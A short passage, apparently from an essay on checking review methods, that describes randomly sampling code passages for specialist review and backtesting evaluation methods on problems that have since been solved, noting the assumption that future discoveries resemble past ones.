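Developers can avoid this assumption for some targets. If nobody has reviewed a million lines of code because reviewing is expensive, a developer can choose a few hundred passages at random and pay specialists to examine them thoroughly. Because the passages are a random sample, the results generalize to the rest of the code, at least for the kinds of fault the specialists can recognize.

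Money doesn't help when the specialists lack the concept a problem requires. The developer could instead take problems that have since been solved, run the tests using only what people knew before the solutions were found, and compare the results with what the solutions required. A record of successes would be some reason to trust the tests on today's open problems, but this assumes that future discoveries will resemble past ones.
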